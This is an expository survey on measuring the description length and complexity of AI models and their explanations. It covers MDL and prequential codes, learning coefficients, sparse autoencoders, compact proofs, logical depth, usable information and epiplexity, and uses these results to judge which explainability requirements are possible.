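Suppose a chatbot's correct reply to a question is 500 words long. At Suzuki and Wang's rates of 4.6 characters per word and 7 bits per character, the reply takes up 16,100 bits. Its complexity can't be much higher, because a program can contain the reply and print it. Even if the model is certain of the correct reply, so that its log perplexity is zero, the minimum explanation length set by the inequality is at most about 16,100 bits. That is about 500 words, which a person can read in a couple of minutes.

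For ordinary prose, the explanation is required to supply almost no information. At one bit per character, which is within the range Kolmogorov reported for Russian literature, the reply has a complexity of around 2,300 bits for someone who knows the language. A model that predicts text as well as Kolmogorov's guessers also has a log perplexity of about 2,300 bits on the reply.

The theorem is weak partly because it allows a separate explanation for every input. It is much stronger for a single explanation of the whole model, because one can treat a long list of questions as one input. Suppose a model can give the birth dates of a million people born in the same century, and the dates follow no pattern. Each date takes about 15 bits, so if a program must be able to calculate all the answers from the explanation, the explanation needs about 15 million bits, or 470,000 words. "It can give the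 birth dates of these million people" is a far better explanation for most readers, but it isn't completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense.

The small terms in the inequality include the length of the interpretation program. This length is indeed small if explanations are written in code, since a short program can run code. But a program that can read English and knows what an educated person knows would be more like a language model, with billions of bits. Subtracting those billions removes the requirement for both the 500-word reply and the million birth dates.

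Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can practically calculate how complex an environment is. They hypothesize that no short program could write text as well as large models do, since no earlier system wrote well enough. The hypothesis is plausible for a chatbot that must know millions of unrelated facts. A similar hypothesis fails for perfect chess because the proof ignores running time, a limitation they acknowledge.

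They also consider only explanations with no errors, but their inequality constrains approximate ones too. An explanation that gives precise probabilities different from the model's is a completely faithful explanation of some other model. If it is too short to contain the facts that the correct answers depend on, that other model must answer badly. A short explanation therefore can't replace the chatbot, though it may still accurately describe how the chatbot treats medical questions or when it refuses to answer.

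Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That assumption is reasonable for models that store a great many facts, but it is too broad for AI in general, since many useful models, such as small decision trees, are their own short and completely faithful explanations.

### When more accuracy does not need more length

In some cases one short explanation is accurate enough for every purpose. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied how well decision trees can approximate a yes/no model. They measured a tree by its depth, the largest number of questions used for any input. If the questions come from a suitably limited set, there are only three possibilities.

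A model that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle illustrates all three. If the tree's questions can only be about a point's height, it can't tell points at the same height apart, so some error always remains. If they can be about which side of any straight line a point is on, the tree can get as close to the circle as desired, but it may need more and more questions when the data crowd around the edge. If no data points fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon that fits in the ring separates the inside from the outside perfectly. When the ring is a tenth as wide as the circle's radius, an octagon fits, so eight questions are enough for any such data and any level of accuracy.

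Bressan and colleagues prove that if the required tree depth has a limit that depends only on the desired accuracy, then one fixed depth works for all accuracies. They do not show how to find the tree, and the fixed depth need not be small in practice. For example, every function of 20 on/off inputs has an exact tree of depth 20, including the coin-flip table, whose tree has about a million end points.

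### Which requirements are possible

Someone writing a requirement can use these results to check whether it is impossible to meet. The table uses a limit of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of Python, and gives every input combination equal weight when counting errors.

| What the explanation must achieve in 1,000 bits | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| No errors, for every model with 20 on/off inputs | No |
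| At least 75% correct, for every such model | No, because the coin-flip table allows only about 52% |
| No errors, for one particular model | Yes for the rule and parity, no for the coin-flip table |
| At least 99% correct, for one particular model | Yes for the rule with 1% of its outputs changed |
| No errors on one input and the 20 that differ from it by a single switch | Yes, for every such model |

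The impossible requirements are those that call for a short and accurate explanation of every model. The theorems don't rule out a short, completely faithful explanation of a particular model, and they rule out even less if some errors are acceptable. A rule that requires "full explainability" without specifying a length or an error rate cannot be checked, and Rao is right to object to such wording.

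Rao proposes that a rule specify the purpose of an explanation, the relevant inputs, the largest tolerable error, and the acceptable type and maximum complexity of the explanation. Riskier uses would have stricter error limits. For the lender, the rule might require a decision tree of at most ten questions that agrees with the model on 99% of applications from adults. The supplier can prove compliance by handing over the tree, which the regulator can test on a sample of applications. Such a tree may exist even if the supplier can't find it, so the rule should also specify whether the lender may use the model in the meantime.

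## Estimating description length in practice

Anyone estimating a real model's description length has to use a computable proxy for its Kolmogorov complexity. Some proxies take seconds to compute, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Others require a researcher to reverse-engineer a network and prove a theorem about it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), conciseness (its length in bits under a stated code) and complexity (the length of its shortest program). Counts measure parsimony, and most other proxies measure conciseness. No proxy measures complexity itself, and conciseness gives only an upper bound on it.

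### Counting parts

The quickest proxy for description length is a count of the model's parts, such as a network's parameters, a linear model's non-zero coefficients, the rules in a list or the leaves of a decision tree (the end points where the tree gives its output). These counts depend heavily on the model's form. A decision tree needs four leaves for the 20-input rule and 1,048,576 for parity, but one short line of Python can compute either.

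To turn a count into a description length, we have to assign a number of bits to each part. For a tree over 20 inputs, one bit per node can record whether it is a question or a leaf, about 4.3 bits can identify the input each question tests, and one bit can give the output at each leaf. With this encoding, the rule's tree takes 24 bits, much less than the 128 bits of the Python version, because the encoding can describe only trees over 20 inputs. Parity's tree takes 7.7 million bits, over seven times as many as the printed table of its outputs.

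Parts of the same kind can also hold very different amounts of information, which is one reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi call parsimony slippery. For example, a model with a single parameter can contain the whole coin-flip table. The parameter is a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the million coin flips, and the model looks up one digit.

Counting every parameter at full precision usually overstates the description length of a trained network, because many of the parameters could change without much effect on the outputs. At the usual 32 bits each, a million parameters take 32 million bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares this with the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. Listing those labels takes 166,000 bits. If every parameter held 32 bits of information, the network's description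 would be about 200 times as long as the list of labels it was trained to predict.

### Running a file compressor

Estimating the complexity of a model's output table with a file compressor such as gzip takes little more effort. The user writes the outputs for all inputs to a file, in numerical order of the inputs, then compresses the file and counts the bits. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the table, so their combined length is an upper bound on its complexity.

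Gzip replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. This compresses the rule's table well, because that table repeats a few simple blocks. It also works on the parity table, whose third quarter repeats the second and whose fourth repeats the first. The coin-flip table has no such pattern, so it stays at about a million bits. The cipher table also stays at about a million bits, although a short program can generate it, so gzip makes the two look equally complex.

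Most models have far too many possible inputs to list, and a sample of outputs can hide the pattern, because the pattern is in how the outputs depend on the inputs. The rule's outputs for a million randomly chosen inputs form a random sequence in which 62.5% of the symbols are 1s. A compressor given only this sequence cannot get it below about 0.95 bits per output. For parity, the limit is one bit per output.

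Compressing the weight file avoids this problem, but the result describes only one set of weights. Engineers shrink networks for use on phones by deleting some weights and rounding the rest. Blier and Ollivier cite a network shrunk this way that was trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The shrunken network still took more than 400,000 bits, more than twice the 199,000 needed to list the labels.

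### Pricing a model together with its data

The minimum description length (MDL) principle takes the inputs into account and prefers the model with the shortest total code for the model plus the data. In a two-part code, a sender first describes the model to a receiver who already has the inputs, then sends whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) uses such a code to choose between rule lists. In a rule list, the first rule that matches an input decides the output, and a default applies if none matches.

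Here is a simplified calculation for 1,000 labelled examples of the 20-input rule. The sender uses five bits to state the number of rules in the list. Each rule takes five bits for its number of conditions, 5.3 bits per condition (which input, and whether it is on or off) and one bit for its output. The default output takes one more bit. The sender then uses 10 bits to state how many labels the list gets wrong, and further bits to identify them.

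| Rule list | Bits for the list | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, send the labels as they are | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always output 1 | 6 | 959 | 965 |
| Copy input 3 | 17 | 549 | 566 |
| The full rule | 34 | 10 | 44 |

With fewer than 40 examples, sending the labels as they are would take fewer bits than stating the full rule. The code also discourages memorising errors. If ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the total for the full rule rises to 122 bits. An extra rule that corrected one of them would cut about 7 bits from the total, but even a rule with only two conditions takes 17 bits to state, and singling out one example usually takes more than two conditions.

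The result depends on what the code can express. A rule list for the parity of 20 inputs needs about half a million rules, each with conditions on all 20. For 1,000 examples, the shortest description is therefore the raw labels, which means that no pattern is detected. If the rules could depend on how many inputs are on, a rule list would be shorter than the raw labels, and the pattern would be detected.

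### Predicting each label from the earlier ones

Two-part codes do badly on neural networks because the weights cost so much to describe. The weights of a network for MNIST take more than 8.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A variational code is cheaper because it sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. With such a code, Blier and Ollivier got the total for the network and the labels down to 22,200 bits. A prequential code, which never sends the weights at all, needed only 4,100. It works as follows:

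1. The sender and receiver agree on a network design and a training procedure, including any random choices. Both have the images.
2. The sender lists the first few labels in full.
3. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

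In prequential coding, a receiver who has decoded all the labels can train the same final network as the sender, so the message conveys both the labels and the model. For MNIST, the message took 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for a plain list of the labels. Exact prequential coding would require retraining after every label, so researchers retrain only at intervals.

Part of the total comes from the extra bits needed while the network is still learning. Suppose a network guesses the first 100 labels of a yes/no task, which takes one bit each. It then learns the pattern and gives the correct answer a probability of 99% for each of the other 900, which takes 0.0145 bits each. The total is 113 bits. At the final rate, all 1,000 labels would have taken 14.5 bits, so learning accounts for the other 98.5. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this difference to estimate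 the description length of the final model alone. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) uses the total to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the data and the model together.

Blier and Ollivier argued only informally that a prequential code contains the length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim: the extra code length due to learning is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The bound applies to a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure tends to produce. The training procedure therefore serves as the reference machine. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise defines the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. If the algorithm never discovers that parity depends on whether a count is odd or even, each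 parity label takes about one bit to encode, so parity appears as complex as coin flips.

A control with random labels can show whether a network has learned anything. A large enough network can memorise random labels and score 100% on its training examples. But when Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels under the variational code, the total description length rose to that of a plain list of the labels, and the weights held no information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies variational and prequential codes to probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a larger network's internal activity. A probe that must be very complex to detect the property then gets a poor score, even if it is accurate.

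Someone with a finished model but not its training procedure can't apply the prequential code to it directly. They can use the model to label new inputs and train a second network on those labels, but the result measures how hard the model is for the second network to learn.

### A short code that training does not find

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that a better code for a transformer's weights can in theory come close to the length of the shortest program. As the limits on the network's size grow, the shortest total description length under their codes comes within a constant of that of the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity. In their proof, the transformer's weights act as an interpreter for a program written at the start of its input, so only the program's length varies with the function being computed.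 If every weight is instead encoded separately, the description length grows with the number of layers and the length of the input, even when the program stays the same.

Shaw and colleagues designed a practical variational code in which groups of weights share a few values, so a weight close to one of those values takes few bits to encode. They tested it by training transformers to compute the parity of strings of 1 to 20 bits and then evaluating them on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

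| Starting weights | Training goal | Bits for the weights | Correct on training strings | Correct on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest total code | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Shortest total code | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The code correctly favours the hand-built weights, which take about 3,000 times fewer bits to describe than the trained ones and are the only ones that work on longer strings. But training from random weights did not find anything close to the hand-built ones. In a simpler experiment, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the shared values, which had merged into a single broad cluster, so repeating an exact value no longer saved many bits. A researcher with only the trained network would have reported 2.8 million bits, with no sign that 870 bits were enough to fit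 the same training strings.

### How far the weights can move

Another approach is to measure how precisely one must specify a network's weights to keep its performance. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss (the error that training is designed to reduce) is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss of at most ε fill a disc of area πε. If the loss is instead w₁², the second weight can take any value within its allowed range, and the area is proportional to √ε. The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε in this area, or in the corresponding volume when there are more weights. It is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second.

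Specifying weights with a loss of at most ε takes roughly λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits for the disc and 5 bits when one weight is free. The local learning coefficient applies the same idea to the region around a particular set of trained weights. It is low when moving the weights in many directions leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect it to the MDL principle. They prove that, for n data points, some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by only about λ log n. The classical result has d/2 in place of λ, where d is the number of parameters, but it assumes that no two sets of weights give the same model. Their proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the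 weights matches the true distribution exactly. Language models trained on internet text can satisfy these assumptions only approximately.

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They let the weights drift randomly from their trained values, while pulling them back towards those values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. One estimate for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

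Urdshals and colleagues compared such estimates with a direct test on Pythia, a family of language models saved at many stages of training. For each saved version, they found the smallest number of distinct values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). However, the fits leave out some versions, and both quantities tend to rise during training, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it appears. The relation was looser when they compressed the models by replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

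The absolute values are a bigger problem. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues call them unrealistic. Taken literally, with a tolerance of 0.5, their formula for rounding implies that an entire language model would fit into a few hundred bits, about the length of a short sentence. The estimates also change with the settings of the random drift, so Urdshals and colleagues compare each model only with itself at other stages of training.

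The estimated coefficient may be too high or too low, so it is not a bound. In the rounding test, the number of weights times the bits per weight is an upper bound on the description length of a model whose loss is higher by a known amount.

### Pricing an explanation

The same methods can measure an explanation of a network, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in its internal activity. Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the activity and how few features are active at a time, which is a measure of parsimony. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to measure conciseness instead. If a dictionary has D features, L of them are active, and the strength of each takes B bits, the description costs at most about

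L × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature.

For GPT-2, a small language model, a typical autoencoder has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, it takes 1,405 bits to describe the activity for one token (a word or part of a word). Sending the 768 raw activity values at the same precision takes 5,376. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate feature for every passage of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. It looks ideal by parsimony, but naming the feature takes 1,999 bits and the total is 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, because they multiply the 1,999 bits by 7 where their formula adds 7.)

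These figures exclude the size of the dictionary. The typical dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. It saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw values, so the total saving exceeds the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. The dictionary of all passages would be far too large to store. The comparison with raw values also favours the autoencoder, because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activity.

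Description length can also help decide when a dictionary should have separate features for combinations. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active 10% of the time, independently. Adding a third feature for "A and B together" always improves sparsity, here by lowering the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19. But it lengthens the description of which features are active from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If A and B are instead active together 9% of the time, so that each rarely occurs alone, the extra feature shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.598 bits and is worth adding.

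Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by training autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error. The widest autoencoder's features resembled whole digits, and the narrowest's resembled small fragments or points. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes, which several digits could share. The researchers judged by eye that strokes are the most natural parts of a handwritten digit, but they did not test whether the strokes helped anyone predict what the network would do.

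Besides shortness, they also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the results, which rules out a code like a zip file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the method gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, but point out that some features of an autoencoder may hardly affect the network's output, so a concise account of the activity can include much that is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) also appeals to description length and reports good reconstructions of images with fewer dictionary entries, although the number of entries is again a count rather than a description length.

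### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A good explanation should also make a model easier to check. Suppose a network reads 20 on/off inputs one at a time and tracks whether the number of "on" inputs so far is odd or even. Someone who doesn't know how the network works can prove that it computes parity only by running it on all 1,048,576 possible inputs, but someone who knows the mechanism needs only 80 checks, because each of the 20 steps has four cases (odd or even so far, next input on or off). No explanation would allow a similar reduction for the coin-flip table.

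Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that one of them gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the number with the most weight, and they confirmed that the others work the same way. They then wrote proofs that use different amounts of this explanation and compared the computation each proof requires with the accuracy it guarantees.

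| What the proof uses | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how it weighs and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof that uses the separate paths is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It works because if a network of this design is right on certain sequences of at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied ones. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and must assume that every leftover error does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the approximation fitted the network more closely, so a good result depends on faithfulness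 as well as brevity.

Proof length reflects the work of checking a proof, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. The brute-force proof has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can generate it by running the network on every input, but it still takes the longest to check.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume the worst case. Small errors in several parts of the network rarely build up in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility unless someone can explain why they don't. In some of the proofs that Gross and colleagues tried, the guarantee fell almost to zero. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

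Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same mathematical task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) summarises a 2025 follow-up that extended the proof method to tasks of this kind. There, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof. Proofs can therefore help researchers choose between rival explanations.

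People had to write all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives a useful guarantee for some individual layers but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises where several features act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

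### Choosing a proxy

| Proxy | Kind of simplicity | What the figure bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Count of parts | Parsimony | Nothing, until each part has a price in bits |
| Compressed table of outputs | Conciseness | The complexity of the function |
| Two-part or prequential code | Conciseness | The complexity of the labels, given the inputs |
| Local learning coefficient | Conciseness of the weights | Nothing, because it is an estimate |
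| Sparse autoencoder priced in bits | Conciseness | The complexity of the approximated activity, if the price includes the dictionary |
| Compact proof | Conciseness of a written-out proof | The model's accuracy, from below |

A count is good enough for comparing two decision trees, or two rule lists, that use the same kinds of question. If the models differ in form, one can write both as programs in the same language and compare the lengths. For a neural network, the prequential code is usually the best choice when the training data and procedure are available, because it gave by far the shortest total description lengths in Blier and Ollivier's comparison. For tracking one network through training, the rounding test takes less compute than the local learning coefficient and is easier for others to check.

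The best way to estimate an explanation's description length depends on the explanation's purpose. Comparing description lengths in bits is a reasonable way to choose between two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. If someone has to rely on a claim about the model's accuracy, only a compact proof offers a guarantee, and so far compact proofs have worked only for very small networks.

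Researchers should first test any proxy on functions whose complexity they already know, such as parity, which is simple, and a table of coin flips, which is almost always complex. A proxy that gives both the same score can't detect that a model is counting, so a high score from it is weak evidence that the model is complex.

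## Measuring complexity for an observer with limited computing power

Gzip gives the cipher table the same score as the coin-flip table. This score is a very poor estimate of the cipher table's Kolmogorov complexity, but it reflects the fact that a reader with an ordinary computer and no key can't predict either table. Several measures include the reader's computing limits in their definitions, without assuming anything about human psychology.

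### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which is why the table of perfect chess moves counts as simple. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the time separately, as logical depth. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) retells Bennett's example of three numbers. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute. A random number of the same size has no short description. The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description too, but finding it requires factoring a 41-digit number.

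The obvious definition of depth is the running time of the shortest program. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) explains that this is unstable, because a program only a few bits longer may be much faster. The definition therefore allows a margin of s bits:

D_s(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

A string is deep if every program that prints it and is close to the shortest possible runs slowly. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, points out that very regular and very random strings are both shallow. A short, fast program can print a row of zeros. For a random string, a program that contains the string and prints it is close to the shortest possible, and it runs quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, but nobody has proved it.

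The rule, parity and the coin-flip table are shallow. The cipher table takes roughly a billion steps to produce, or a few seconds. Even the chess table is shallow for its size, because working backwards takes perhaps a thousand steps per position, and any program needs at least one step to write each entry. A better example of depth is a list of perfect moves for a million chess positions chosen by a short program. As far as anyone knows, a program can produce this list quickly only by containing it, and short programs must first work through a vast number of other positions.

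Depth is uncomputable because it depends on K(x), and a small change in the margin s can change it enormously. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings whose depth, for one choice of margins, grows faster than any computable function. With one more bit of margin for each string, a program can compute these depths.

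### Levin's complexity

Leonid Levin combined length and time in one number. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : p prints x within t steps },

so each doubling of the running time costs one bit. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes. A program that contains x sets an upper limit, and any program that beats it must be short and must finish within a known time, so the search comes to an end. That search takes exponential time. Whether a fast method exists is a long-standing open problem, according to Goldberg and colleagues.

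The logarithm in Kt comes from the time needed to search for a program. Suppose a search gives each n-bit program a share 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It then needs about 2ⁿ × t steps to finish a program that takes t steps by itself, and the logarithm of that total is n + log₂ t. Kt therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long a blind search would take to find a description.

The penalty for time is far too small for someone who already has the description and must use it. A billion steps add 30 bits to the cipher table's score, which is still at most tens of thousands of bits, compared with about a million for the coin-flip table. Filling in the chess table would take around 10⁴³ steps, which adds only 143 bits, although any existing computer would need far longer than the age of the universe to finish.

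### What a restricted reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) starts from the set of predictors a reader can use. It gives the example of intercepted messages that are encrypted. In standard information theory, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But most readers learn nothing from the messages until someone has decrypted them.

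Let V be the family of predictors available to the reader. For each input x, a predictor f in V gives every possible output y a probability f[x](y). The reader's remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves,

and the usable information is the drop in uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of a reader who sees no input. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of noise, I_V is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

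Suppose the reader can use any decision tree up to a certain depth. The table gives the usable information, in bits per output, when all input combinations are equally common.

| Questions allowed | Rule | Parity | Coin-flip or cipher table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The rule becomes clearer with each question. Parity provides no information until the last question, because it depends on every input. A reader who can count would get the full bit from parity at once.

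Usable information differs from Shannon information in two ways that make it suitable for studying explanations. First, computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, but no processing can increase Shannon information. Second, usable information depends on direction, since computing an output from an input may be easy even when recovering the input from the output is infeasible. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is limited, usable information can be estimated from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

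Researchers have applied the idea to trained networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) observes that a network's internal activity can contain full information about a property, but in a form too tangled for a simple predictor to use much of it. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) studies how complex a vision model's features are and relates usable information to Levin's and Kolmogorov's measures.

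A problem with this definition is that it counts the best predictor in V even if the reader could never find it. Suppose V is all programs that finish within a second. One of them is the cipher with the correct key built in, so the cipher table has a full bit of usable information even for a reader who doesn't know the key. Finzi and colleagues object more generally that the definition limits the time for using a predictor but not for finding one.

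### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into structure that a time-limited observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. They take the two-part code of the MDL principle and add a time limit. Let X be the data, treated as random. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data within T steps, and can also generate samples within that time, choose the one that minimises

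|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity S_T(X), short for epistemic complexity. The other term is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the unpredictable part.

For the cipher table, suppose someone draws the 128-bit key at random and the observer must choose P beforehand. A program could average its predictions over all 2¹²⁸ keys, but it would run out of time. Finzi and colleagues prove a general result for generators whose output no fast program can tell from coin flips, apart from a tiny advantage ε. For n bits of output,

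H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. The theorem is about what happens as keys get longer, but if it is a fair guide to a 128-bit key, the table holds about 1,048,576 bits of noise and almost no structure. Levin's complexity and time-capped Kolmogorov complexity both rate the same table as simple.

This result requires the key to be random. If the key is fixed, P can contain it, and the best program is then the cipher with its key, which predicts every line. Finzi and colleagues use such a program in one of their proofs. With a fixed key, the whole table would count as structure, even for an observer who cannot discover the key. Anyone who applies the definition to a single model therefore has to say what the observer doesn't know and treat that as random.

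Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. This happens to restore the expected result for a fixed key, because training would not find the key. One method measures the area under the training curve above its final level, which is the part of a prequential code's length due to learning. It is quick but not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound on anything. The other method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and counts only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This gives an actual code for the student with a known running time, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first method's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

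The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that change in steps. A fixed rule decides whether a cell will be on after the next step by looking at that cell and the ones immediately to its left and right. There are 256 possible rules, all about equally short. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly, so both measures were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so nearly everything counted as noise. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide, and the models kept learning more about them throughout training, so it had by far the most structure.

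More computing power can also make the same data simpler. With a small budget, a model predicting rule 54 had to learn how the different shapes behave, and the data's epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, a model that applied the rule step by step did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Chess is probably similar. Someone with unlimited time needs only the rules and an exhaustive search, while a player with limited time needs something like AlphaZero's millions of parameters, which is why the four grandmasters still had something to learn.

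Finzi and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same chess games. The data was harder to predict for models given the final board before the moves, but these models learned more structure from it. They later did as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the usual order, and better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, web text had the most structure and small photographs had the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs counted as noise. The theoretical results are much weaker than these measurements, because the amount of structure that Finzi and colleagues can prove exists grows only with the logarithm of the data's size.

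Epiplexity was designed for choosing training data, where more structure is better. To judge a model, one can have it label a large set of inputs and measure the labels given the inputs, which the definition permits. The epiplexity, S_T, is then roughly how much a reader has to learn to predict the model, and H_T is how much will still surprise them. Both numbers are necessary because parity and the coin-flip table both have low epiplexity, and only H_T separates parity, which has no noise, from the table, which is almost all noise.

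### The cost of answering questions about a model

People often want to know more about a decision than the model's output. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an author whose paper a journal's software has rejected. The editor might tell the author the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, which of its features were enough for rejection regardless of the others, or what share of papers with a given feature are accepted. Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

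The 20-input rule illustrates this because it is also a linear model, which outputs 1 if 2·x₃ + x₁ − x₂ is at least 1. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 2 is off, so the total is 3. We can find the smallest change that flips the output by switching inputs in order of how much each lowers the total, largest first. Switching input 3 lowers the total to 1, which isn't enough, and switching input 1 as well lowers it to 0, so flipping the output takes two changes. The same method works for every linear model. Input 3 alone is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output.

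In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question about a model with on/off inputs | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes flip the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the output? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
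| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give 1? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete question is as hard as an NP-complete one, but its quickly checkable answer is "no", which can be confirmed, for example, when given a completion with a different output. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems believed to stay hard even for a computer that can solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. These questions are hard to answer about networks because networks can imitate any logical formula, so a method that worked for all networks would solve every puzzle a formula can express.

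The table supports the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, though linear models and networks tie on counting. It doesn't show whether trees or linear models are easier overall. Finding the shortest sufficient reason in a tree is NP-complete, even though people often regard a tree as its own explanation. Counting is hard for linear models because it means counting the combinations of weights that pass a threshold. This difficulty matters less in practice because a fast approximation exists for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

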